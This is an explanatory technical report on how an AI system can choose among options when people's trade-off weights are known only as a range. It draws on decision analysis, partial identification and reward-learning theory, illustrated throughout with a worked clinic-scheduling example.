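# Acting on a range of value weights: decision rules for AI when human trade-offs are only partly known

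## The problem: a range of weights instead of one number

Many decisions trade one good against another. Past a certain point, for example, a clinic can treat more patients only by spreading its appointments less evenly among the people who need them. Multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of operational research that handles such choices, scores every option on each good separately (the goods are the *criteria*) and then combines the scores. An AI system that acts for people has the same task, but the rate at which it should trade one good for another has to come from those people. What they say or do usually narrows that rate only to a range, and the AI may still have to choose an option.

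### Scores, weights and scales

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted sum. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, a survey of decision methods that work without exact weights, write the value of an option x as

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is the option's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. With two criteria a single number w is enough, since the other weight must be 1 − w.

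The weights in such a sum set the rate at which one value trades against another. If fairness has weight w and patients treated has weight 1 − w, one point of fairness is worth w/(1 − w) points of patients treated. That is one point when w = 0.5 and a quarter of a point when w = 0.2.

The rate depends on how many patients a point represents. Suppose the 100 points of the patients scale cover a difference of 500 patients a month, so that a point is five patients. Someone who puts a weight of w = 0.5 on fairness would then give up five patients for a point of fairness. If the 100 points cover 1,000 patients instead, a point is ten patients, and the same person would give up half a point for a point of fairness. Their weight on fairness drops from 0.5 to one third, even though their preferences haven't changed.

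A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, not just on how important it is. In the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety but should give it a low weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. Swing weighting accounts for this by having people compare the step from worst to best on one criterion with the step from worst to best on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) rejects as invalid any weights that people assign from the names of the criteria alone. Even with the right method, people often change their weights too little when the range of a scale changes, according to *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis*. An AI therefore learns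 very little from a statement like "fairness counts for 40 per cent" unless it also has the scales.

Scores can reflect diminishing returns. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. A score of zero marks the bottom of the range under consideration, not the absence of the good, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. The sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the level of a third. When a person asked for a trade-off answers "it depends", the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take the reluctance seriously, since the model may be wrong for that decision.

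### Five plans for a clinic

Suppose an AI must pick one of five plans for allocating a clinic's appointments. Each plan has two scores from 0 to 100, one for fairness and one for the number of patients treated. Data from people's answers and choices place the weight w on fairness between 0.2 and 0.7. For now, we take these bounds as given and leave aside how they are derived.

| Plan | Fairness | Patients treated | Value at weight w | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.7 |
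|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 100 − 90w | 82 | 37 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100w | 20 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 70 − 30w | 64 | 49 |
| E | 42 | 58 | 58 − 16w | 54.8 | 46.8 |

At the lower end of this range, a point of fairness is worth a quarter of a point of patients treated. At the upper end, it is worth two and a third points, more than nine times as much.

Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find each plan's lowest value, because each plan's value is a straight line in w. Plans A, D and E score higher on patients than on fairness, so they lose value as w rises and are lowest at 0.7. B is lowest at 0.2, and C is worth 50 throughout. The gap between any two plans is also a straight line in w, so the largest amount by which one plan can trail another also occurs at an end. With three or more criteria and linear limits on the weights, checking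 the corners of the permitted region is enough to find both the lowest values and the largest gaps.

A plan can come first inside the range without coming first at either end. Plan D does so at w = 0.52, where it scores 54.4, against 53.2 for A and 52 for B.

### The feasible set

Econometricians call this situation *partial identification*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defines a quantity as partially identified when the data and assumptions together place it in a set smaller than the range of logical possibilities but larger than a single point. The weight on fairness could logically lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the evidence narrows it to between 0.2 and 0.7.

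More data of the same sort may not narrow the range. Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. In his simple example of missing answers, suppose 80 per cent of the people in a survey reply, and 60 per cent of those say yes. The share of the whole group who would say yes is then between 48 per cent (if everyone who did not reply would have said no) and 68 per cent (if they would all have said yes). Doubling the sample at the same response rate leaves that 20-point gap unchanged. An assumption about the people who did not reply would close it, but under what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, therefore has the analyst start with the set of values that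 the data alone allow, then add assumptions and report how far each one shrinks the set.

The same problem arises in reward learning, the part of machine learning that uses human behaviour or comparisons to infer what an AI should pursue. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. The reward functions that meet all the constraints form the *feasible set*. Decision analysts speak of feasible weights in the same sense, so this report uses "feasible set" for all the weights or reward functions consistent with the human data and the stated assumptions. An AI whose instructions contain the whole set rather than one member has a *set-valued specification*.

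Most existing reward-learning methods, Lazzati and Metelli write, draw an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and then act as if it were the true one. In the clinic, one developer's software might settle on w = 0.3 and choose plan A, worth 73 at that weight. Another developer's software, fitted to the same evidence, might settle on w = 0.6 and choose plan B, worth 60 at that weight. Plan A treats the most patients but has the lowest fairness score of the five plans, while plan B has the highest fairness score but treats the fewest patients. The clinics' plans would differ because of an arbitrary choice in the software, not because of any fact about the community or any value judgement that someone made.

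A much smaller change in the weights can be enough to change which option comes first. In a worked example in the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, one option leads by 85 points to 78.5. When the weight on one of four criteria rises from 50 to 60 per cent, with small cuts to other weights, that option falls behind by 82.5 to 83.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists have long defended choosing one, usually the simplest. Manski quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who conceded that such a choice must "to some extent be arbitrary". Manski also knows of no work in the philosophy of science on whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. Simplicity seems an even weaker reason for choosing a weight. The simplest choice would presumably be w = 0.5, but equal weights on one scale are unequal weights on another,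 as the stretched patients scale showed.

Every way of choosing from the range involves some value judgement, as a defender of single weights could point out, and this is as true of a cautious rule as of a random draw. If one plan ranked first at every feasible weight, the draw would do no harm. Otherwise, a rule has the advantage that people can inspect it and object to it before it is used, whereas with an arbitrary draw they can object only to the result.

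### Where the idea comes from

Keeping the whole set is an old idea with several sources. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that given any two options, a person prefers one of them or finds them equally good. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, already thought this assumption very dubious. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory without it, and *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) showed when a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. Decision analysts, whose field took shape in the 1960s, had more practical reasons. Exact weights take time and effort to obtain, and clients may distrust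 results that rest on answers they never felt sure of. In econometrics, the early results were scattered, beginning with Ragnar Frisch's 1934 bounds on a regression slope when the explanatory variable is measured with error. Systematic work, much of it Manski's, followed from about 1990.

The representation by sets of utilities is easy to state. For a set U of utility functions,

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

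If the functions disagree, the preference leaves x and y unranked. Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of prizes does. McCarthy and colleagues later found that independence and the usual continuity axiom do not guarantee such a representation when the space of options has uncountable dimension.

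In the clinic example, U contains one function for each w from 0.2 to 0.7. Plan A beats plan B by 82 to 20 at w = 0.2 and loses by 37 to 70 at w = 0.7, so the two are unranked. This is different from being equally good. If A's fairness score rose from 10 to 11, a person who had found the plans exactly equal would now choose A. Under the set of weights, the plans would remain unranked, because B would still win at w = 0.7, by 70 to 37.7.

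### Three things a range can stand for

The table would look the same whatever lay behind the range, but an AI's next step should depend on it.

There may be a true weight that the AI does not know. The clinic's director has firm views and would answer every trade-off question the same way tomorrow, but has so far answered only a few. Asking more questions then shrinks the feasible set towards a point. Salo and Hämäläinen prefer to call such information "incomplete" rather than "imprecise", because the bounds are exact and further statements can complete it. Sometimes the weight becomes known without more questions. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes planning problems in which the weights depend on market prices that may change before the plan is ready. The system prepares a set of plans that includes a best one for every weight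 that might apply, and chooses among them once the prices are known.

Or the director may have no settled weight. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient who can hardly put into words an exact trade-off between the chance of a cure and the side effects of treatment. The patient may have an exact trade-off that is hard to state, or may not have one at all. A patient without one has *incomplete preferences*, which no single reward or utility function can represent exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point against the usual practice in AI, with experimental support.

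Common ways of collecting data hide this possibility. To train language models, developers often show a person two answers and require a choice, with no option to say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the AI, since she may choose at random and so reverse herself on another day. An AI that assumes she has one true weight would treat those reversals as noise around that weight and keep asking.

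The range can also cover several people who disagree. The nurses may hold firmly to w = 0.7 and the finance office to w = 0.2, in which case more questions would only confirm the disagreement. The feasible set then has two members, and filling in the interval between them is a further assumption. This assumption makes no difference when comparing two plans. If nurses and finance office both rank D above E, so would anyone with a weight in between, because the difference in value between the plans changes linearly with the weight. The assumption does matter when picking the best plan, since D comes first at w = 0.52, a weight that nobody in the clinic holds. Facilitators of decision workshops first try to bring the participants to a consensus, and where that fails the Government Analysis Function suggests that analysts consider building the variation in preferences into the model. Measuring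 the weights cannot determine how much say each side should have.

### The rules on offer

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) made an early proposal to give AI systems objectives that rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. Eckersley identified the proposal's largest difficulty as how the system should act when the choice is uncertain. Decision theorists have several answers. An AI can start by discarding options that some other option matches or beats at every feasible weight (*dominance*). Among the remaining options, *maximin* picks the one whose lowest value over the feasible set is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret at a given weight is how far an option falls below the best option at that weight. Other rules use one *central* weight vector or an average over all the feasible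 weights, which requires a probability for each. The AI may also put off the choice by asking a question that would shrink the feasible set (*elicitation*), or by waiting or handing the decision to a person (*deferral*).

These rules can recommend different plans from the same table. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that group members may argue for whichever rule favours the option they already wanted, and they advise settling in advance the principles for applying decision rules.

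## Building the feasible set from human data

In the clinic example, the weight on fairness lies between 0.2 and 0.7 because of two answers from the clinic's director. The director would accept 10 fewer points of patients treated in return for 40 more points of fairness. At weight w, the gain is worth 40w and the loss 10(1 − w), so this answer means that

40w ≥ 10(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.2.

The director would not, however, give up 70 points of patients treated for 30 points of fairness. This means that

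30w ≤ 70(1 − w), which gives w ≤ 0.7.

Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a cut-off, and the feasible set contains the weights that survive both.

### Turning answers and behaviour into constraints

Any comparison of two options works in the same way. If a person likes option x at least as much as option y, then

w₁[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(x) − vₙ(y)] ≥ 0.

The AI already knows the scores, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. The weights that satisfy it form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that satisfy several such inequalities, are non-negative and add up to 1 form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides and corners.

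Rankings of the criteria are often the easiest data to get because, as Sarabando and Dias (2009) point out in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, people find value judgements easier to express in words than in numbers. A full ranking gives the constraints w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0. In the clinic, ranking the number of patients treated above fairness would give w ≤ 0.5. With three criteria, a full ranking leaves one sixth of the possible weights, since there are six orders and each covers an equal share. That still allows the top criterion any weight from one third to 1. A ranking, like exact weights, depends on how each criterion is scaled.

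Ratio bounds are more precise. If the director says that a point of fairness is worth at least a quarter of a point of patients treated and at most two and a third points, the range is again 0.2 to 0.7. Salo and Hämäläinen list several other kinds of statement that give linear constraints, such as a minimum gap between two weights or a comparison of one gap with another. But the statement "the most important criterion is either cost or quality" doesn't give linear constraints. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 on cost, quality and speed satisfy it because cost ties for first place, and weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it because quality does. The weights halfway between them, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, violate it because they put speed first. The feasible set is then a union of polytopes, and the AI has to check the corners of each piece.

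A person's behaviour also constrains the feasible set, if the AI knows what else the person could have done. Suppose the director picks plan D from the five plans. D must then be at least as good as A, which requires w ≥ 0.5, and at least as good as B, which requires w ≤ 0.538. If the director had picked A, the AI would have learned only that w ≤ 0.5. For behaviour over many steps, Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set as all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

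### Why more data may never yield a point

Suppose the AI could only ask the director to compare the five plans with one another. Anyone with a weight below 0.5 would rank them A, D, E, C, B. If the director gave that ranking, every weight from 0 to 0.5 would stay in the feasible set, however often the AI repeated the ten possible comparisons. This doesn't affect the choice among these five plans, because A comes first at all of those weights. But a sixth plan, with 60 points for fairness and 80 for patients treated, would be the favourite of someone with a weight of 0.45 and not of someone with a weight of 0.05.

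In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour over time, the ambiguity goes deeper. The person observed moves between states and takes an action in each, and the *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observer knows the policy exactly, as if after watching forever. They also assumed that the person chooses somewhat at random but favours better actions. They proved that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function fits the policy:

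f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and λ sets how random the choices are. The sum runs over all possible next states. The number v(s) is the total value, present and future, of being in state s, and the policy does not determine it. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom.

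The ambiguity arises because behaviour reflects both immediate and future rewards. Someone may take a job because they enjoy it or because it leads to a better one, and watching them take it repeatedly will not reveal which. It would help to see whether they also take it when it doesn't lead to a better one. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward, observed under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

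A deadline can also help, since the future matters less as the end approaches. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) proved necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward in environments without chance and gave algorithms to test for them. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to environments with chance, assuming that the reward stays the same over time and that the reward at the end is known. Even then, identification fails if there are two groups of states and every action moves the person from one group to the other. Adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other would leave behaviour unchanged, because the changes cancel after discounting.

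Later work confirms the basic limit in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to 2002 econometric work on dynamic choice, and describes how each field restores a unique answer by adding a normalisation. The normalisation picks one member of the feasible set without new evidence about the person. For settings where several agents interact, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour, and finds that observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover even that.

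*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data would leave open even if the data were infinite. It shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons give only an order, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how strong a preference is. Suppose people choose A over D with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value. The person with weight 0.05 sees a gap of 27 points and would choose A about 94 per cent of the time, while the person with weight 0.45 sees a gap of 3 points and would do so about 57 per cent of the time. Repeated questions would therefore tell them apart, but only if the formula for the noise is right.

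Skalse and colleagues also compare the ambiguity in the data with the ambiguity that is acceptable for a task. If every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same best policy, the AI can act without knowing which is true. This may no longer hold in a new environment. They prove that the learned reward can be almost arbitrary where the effects of actions differ from those in training, at least when rewards may depend on the state an action leads to.

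These results leave almost any reward function possible. An AI that knows the criteria and needs only their weights can rule out most of the alternatives, because they would not be weighted sums of those criteria. A range of weights usually remains, like the one from 0 to 0.5 above, and only a new kind of question can narrow it.

### How the set can lose the true weight

Mistakes in the answers or assumptions behind the feasible set make it unreliable. Suppose the director later refuses to give up 10 points of patients treated for 50 of fairness. This requires w ≤ 0.167, which contradicts the earlier w ≥ 0.2, so the feasible set is empty. Salo and Hämäläinen describe two ways to deal with such conflicts. An analyst can ask the person to revise or withdraw earlier statements until the rest are consistent. Software can find the smallest number of statements to drop, but these may be the ones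 the person is surest of. Alternatively, the analyst can show the person what the earlier statements imply before each new one. This keeps the set from becoming empty, but it may also lead people to give new answers that agree with an earlier mistake.

An empty set makes the problem visible, but a single wrong answer may go unnoticed. Suppose the true weight on fairness is 0.8. The director should then have agreed to give up 70 points of patients treated for 30 of fairness, because the gain is worth 24 and the loss 14, but misread the question and refused. The AI still gets the range 0.2 to 0.7, which looks normal. On that range, D's regret is at most 21, reached at w = 0.7, where B is worth 70 and D 49. At the true weight, B is worth 80 and D 46, so D's regret is 34.

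Later correct answers cannot restore 0.8, because each new answer only removes weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that one false comparison permanently excludes the true reward function. Such errors are hard to avoid. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only 35 per cent.

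*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) simulated people with this error rate choosing among 1,000 options. A standard method that treats every answer as a hard constraint found the best option in 60 per cent of runs with three criteria and 28 per cent with six. Every option was best under some set of weights, so many may have been close in value, and missing the best one may not have lost much value.

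If the AI misunderstands how a person decides, even an honest, careful answer can lead it to exclude the truth. Suppose someone gives 70 per cent of the weight to whichever of a plan's two scores is lower. By that measure C is worth 50, D 49, E 46.8, A 37 and B 30, so they choose C. An AI that assumes a weighted sum would conclude that w ≥ 0.556, because C beat A, and that w ≤ 0.5, because C beat B. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the feasible set is empty even though the person made no mistake.

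Behaviour is harder to interpret than answers. Most methods assume that people act optimally, perhaps with some random noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount the future and respond to risk in ways that these models leave out. The AI may also be wrong about which options a person had. If the director chose D when only C, D and E were available, the choice implies only that w ≤ 0.667. An AI that thinks all five plans were available would infer that w is between 0.5 and 0.538.

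In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They count a model as robust only if the error stays small for every possible reward function, so typical errors could be smaller. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, also found large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. In the essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that modelling people accurately would be valuable because there is far more ordinary behaviour to learn from than labelled comparisons.

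**Missing criteria.** The director's refusal could also have been correct. Suppose giving up 70 points of patients treated for 30 of fairness would also have meant longer journeys for patients, which the AI does not score. At w = 0.8, the trade gains a net 10 points on the two scored criteria. If the longer journeys outweigh that gain, the director is right to refuse, and the AI wrongly concludes that fairness matters less than it does. Asking again would not expose the error, because the director would give the same answer.

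**Effects of the question.** The weights people give also depend on how the analyst asks. Sarabando and Dias treat it as established that weights are affected by the questioning technique, by the use of hierarchies, in which broad criteria branch into narrower ones, and by people's tendency to adjust too little when a scale changes. When the patients scale doubled in the earlier example, the weight on fairness should have fallen to one third. Someone who lowered it only to 0.45 would appear willing to give up about eight patients for a point of fairness, instead of five.

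Splitting a criterion can have a similar effect, which decision analysts call splitting bias. Suppose a person tends to spread weight evenly over whatever list they see. Given fairness and patients treated, they put half the weight on fairness. If the analyst splits fairness into fairness between districts and fairness between age groups, they give each of the three items a third, and the total weight on fairness rises to two thirds. An AI that asks in only one format will get a range that leaves out this variation. It could ask in two formats and keep every weight consistent with the answers to either. Intersecting the two ranges would be safe only if both formats were unbiased.

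### Allowing for error, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a margin of error. One of the feasible sets that Lazzati and Metelli list allows a demonstrator to fall short of the best behaviour by up to t, and the same idea works for answers. If the director might misjudge a trade by up to t points, the two answers give

w ≥ (10 − t)/50 and w ≤ (70 + t)/100.

A margin of 10 points is just enough to put 0.8 back in the set. Margins work well for mistakes on close calls, but someone who misreads a question can be wrong by any amount.

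Another remedy is to count mistakes regardless of their size. If each of ten answers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the true weight will conflict with at most two of them 93 per cent of the time, and with at most three 99 per cent of the time. Keeping every weight that conflicts with no more than three answers therefore gives a 99 per cent *confidence set*, meaning that the procedure produces a set containing the true weight 99 per cent of the time. The AI needs to know the error rate to choose this cutoff. Escamocher and colleagues use a method that doesn't require the error rate. They find the weight that conflicts with the fewest answers and keep every weight with at most two more conflicts than that one. In their simulations with a 10 per cent error rate, this method found the best option in 97 to 100 per cent of runs, but it took two to three times as many questions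 as the method with hard constraints. In a separate test with four criteria, accuracy fell to 88 per cent when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

Some answers deserve more trust than others. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, give each answer a confidence level between 0 and 1. Weights that agree with the answer keep a *possibility* of 1, and the others drop to 1 minus the confidence level. Suppose the director's refusal, which implies w ≤ 0.7, has a confidence level of 0.7. Weights above 0.7 then have a possibility of 0.3. The director next says, with confidence 0.9, that they would give up 75 points of patients treated for 25 of fairness, which requires w ≥ 0.75. Taking the lower of the two possibilities at each weight gives 0.3 from 0.75 upwards and 0.1 below. The true weight of 0.8 is now among the most plausible, whereas hard constraints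 would have left no feasible weights. Because no weight has a possibility of 1 any more, the AI can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a slip or a bad model.

Adam and Destercke tested this on 200 simulated problems with four criteria, scored from 0 to 1, and people who answered at random 30 per cent of the time. The average true regret was 0.105 with hard constraints and 0.044 with a confidence level of 0.7. Part of the improvement came from the confidence-based method stopping once the answers conflicted, sometimes after only three questions. The method with hard constraints did not detect these conflicts, and the regret it calculated kept falling even when the true regret rose.

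For reward functions too complex to write as a few weights, Xie and colleagues group the answers into batches. With batches of ten and an assumed error rate of 20 per cent, they keep every reward function that agrees with at least eight answers in each batch. This keeps the true reward function as long as no batch contains more than two false answers. They tested the method on simulated robots, where a program ranked pairs of movements and gave some false answers. In a walking task with 30 per cent false answers, the method scored 417 and a standard method scored 277, compared with 473 for the true reward function. With no false answers, the two methods did about equally well.

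In the main tests, Xie and colleagues set the assumed error rate equal to the real one. A separate test suggested that assuming somewhat too many errors does little harm, while assuming none does a lot. Getting the average error rate right is also not enough for the guarantee to hold. If each answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, about a third of all batches of ten will contain more than two false answers, and one such batch can exclude the truth for good. None of these simulations covers a bias that pushes all of a person's answers the same way. Those answers can all agree, so counting conflicts would not reveal the bias.

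All the remedies make the feasible set wider, which weakens what the AI can promise about any plan. For the clinic, the effect on plan D is easy to calculate:

| Margin of error on each answer | Feasible weights | D's largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 to 0.7 | 21 |
| 5 points | 0.1 to 0.75 | 27.5 |
| 10 points | 0 to 0.8 | 34 |
| Answers ignored | 0 to 1 | 60 |

With the 10-point margin, the AI can guarantee only 34, but that guarantee holds if the true weight is 0.8. A wider set can also leave more pairs of plans unranked. D beats E at every weight up to 0.8, but E beats D above 0.857, so an AI that ignored the director's answers could not rank the two.

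## Ruling options out before choosing one

Before an AI decides how cautious to be, it can discard any plan that would be a poor choice for the clinic whatever the right weight turns out to be. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares three screens that do this. They were built for uncertain probabilities but work the same way for uncertain weights. Below, W is the feasible set of weights and V(x; w) is the value of option x at weight w.

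### Three screens of rising strength

*Interval dominance* compares the ranges of value. Option x eliminates option y if the lowest value of x is above the highest value of y:

min V(x; w) > max V(y; w), each taken over all w in W.

In the clinic, plan C has the highest minimum, 50, so this screen removes only plans that never reach 50. All five plans reach 50, so it removes none of them.

The screen is weak because it compares the two options at different weights. D has its lowest value, 49, at w = 0.7, while E has its highest value, 54.8, at w = 0.2. The ranges overlap, but w cannot be both 0.7 and 0.2. Denœux (*Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, 2019) objects to interval dominance for this reason.

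*Maximality* compares options at the same weight. Option x dominates option y if

V(x; w) − V(y; w) ≥ 0 for every w in W, and V(x; w) − V(y; w) > 0 for some w in W.

An option is maximal if no other single option dominates it. D leads E by 12 − 14w, which is 9.2 points at w = 0.2 and 2.2 points at w = 0.7, so D dominates E and rules it out. The other plans are all maximal, because none scores below the same alternative at both ends of the range. C, for example, beats B when w is below 0.5, A when w is above 0.556, and D when w is above 0.667.

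*E-admissibility* requires one weight at which an option holds its own against all its rivals at once. Option x passes if

there is a w in W such that V(x; w) ≥ V(y; w) for every option y.

A is best for w up to 0.5, D from 0.5 to 0.538, and B above that. C is never best, because it does at least as well as B only when w is 0.5 or less, and at least as well as D only when w is 0.667 or more.

| Plan | Range of value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
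|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 to 82 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| B | 20 to 70 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| C | 50 | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| D | 49 to 64 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| E | 46.8 to 54.8 | Stays | Goes | Goes |

Troffaes proves that the surviving sets are nested in this order once dominated options are removed. That condition matters when options tie. If the feasible range ended at 0.5, D would tie with A at that weight and lose to it at every lower one. D would then count as E-admissible even though A dominates it, so an AI should remove dominated options first.

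### Computing the screens

Simple arithmetic is enough for each screen when there are two criteria, but with more, a computer solves each screen as a set of *linear programs*, which minimise or maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the weights, and the constraints are those that define W.

For interval dominance, the computer finds each option's lowest value by solving

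minimise w₁v₁(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) over w in W,

and its highest value by maximising the same sum. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax and Interval Dominance*, count 2k − 1 programs for k options, since the option with the highest minimum passes automatically.

For maximality, the computer takes each ordered pair of options and solves

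minimise w₁[v₁(x) − v₁(y)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(x) − vₙ(y)] over w in W.

If the minimum of x's value minus y's across the allowed weights is positive, x dominates y. If the minimum is zero, x dominates y only if x is also better at some weight. There are k² − k ordered pairs to check, so 1,000 options require solving 999,000 optimization problems, compared with 1,999 for interval dominance. Troffaes therefore suggests interval dominance as a first pass, because the stricter screens would also remove any option it removes.

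E-admissibility takes one larger program per option:

minimise λ over w in W and λ ≥ 0, subject to V(y; w) − V(x; w) ≤ λ for every other option y.

Here λ is the amount by which x falls short of the best option. If λ can be zero at some feasible weight, x is E-admissible. The smallest λ for C is 3.85, at w = 0.538, so C is at least 3.85 points worse than the best plan at every feasible weight. Denœux gives a version with a separate shortfall for each rival, which produces the same result.

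The dominance test has a second form that is easier to explain to the person whose weights are in question. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, prove that x dominates y, in the sense of being at least as good at every feasible weight, exactly when the step from y to x is at least as good on every criterion as some combination of trades the person has already accepted, each scaled up or down as needed. In the clinic, moving from E to D loses 2 points of fairness and gains 12 points of patients treated. The director has already refused to give up 70 points of patients treated for 30 of fairness, and so accepts the reverse trade. Scaled down by a factor of 15, that trade gives up 2 points of fairness for about 4.7 points of patients treated, which is less than the 12 gained by moving to D. The AI can give this as its reason for dropping E, and the director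 can object if the earlier answer was a mistake.

### Maximality or E-admissibility

The statistician Peter Walley, who introduced maximality, based it on comparisons between pairs of options. In Walley's theory, a person strictly prefers x to y if they would pay something to have x instead of y. Maximality rules out an option only if the person would pay to swap it for some particular alternative. The director should be willing to pay to swap E for D, but not to swap C for any of the other four plans.

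The philosopher Isaac Levi defended E-admissibility, under which an option must be best by at least one of the standards the person has not ruled out. C fails this test because, whatever the director's weight is, at least one of A, B and D would serve better. The AI can see this only by considering all the plans together. Compared with any one of those three plans alone, C passes both maximality and E-admissibility, because the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

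*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a set of conditions for each rule that only that rule satisfies. The conditions show what someone commits to by adopting either rule, but they don't settle which conditions an AI should meet. Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility, largely because of an argument about lotteries.

Suppose the AI could choose D with probability 10/13 and B with probability 3/13. The expected value would be

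(10/13)(70 − 30w) + (3/13)(100w) = 700/13 ≈ 53.8.

The terms in w cancel, so the lottery is worth 53.8 at every weight and dominates C, which is worth 50. Any probability of B between 5 and 31 per cent gives a lottery that dominates C. Once lotteries are among the options, maximality removes C as well.

This works whenever W is convex, meaning it contains every weight between any two of its members. If an option is best at some weight, no lottery can beat it at that weight, because a lottery's value is an average of the options' values, none of which is higher. Conversely, if an option is never best, some lottery beats it throughout W. The two screens therefore rule out the same options when every lottery is available.

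This argument for dropping C depends on whether the clinic would accept the lottery. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. The clinic might avoid chance by running D for ten weeks in every thirteen and B for the other three. If every week counts equally, this schedule would average 53.8 on each criterion, better than C on both.

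The guide, however, distinguishes users who care about the average over many runs from users who care about how each run turns out. The distinction makes no difference with a weighted sum, but it matters for the person in the earlier example who gives 70 per cent of the weight to whichever score is lower. Judged on its average scores, the mixture is worth 53.8 to them. Judged week by week, D is worth 49 and B only 30, so the mixture is worth about 44.6, and C is better at 50. An AI that is unsure whether a weighted sum fits the person has some reason to keep C.

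Maximality is also safer when the feasible set W covers people who disagree. Suppose W contains only the finance office's w = 0.2 and the nurses' w = 0.7, so it isn't convex. A is best for the finance office and B is best for the nurses, so E-admissibility removes every compromise, including D. For the finance office, D scores 64 and B scores 20. For the nurses, D scores 49 and A scores 37. No lottery among the other plans beats D for both groups. Maximality keeps D, which is useful if an AI is looking for a plan that both groups could accept.

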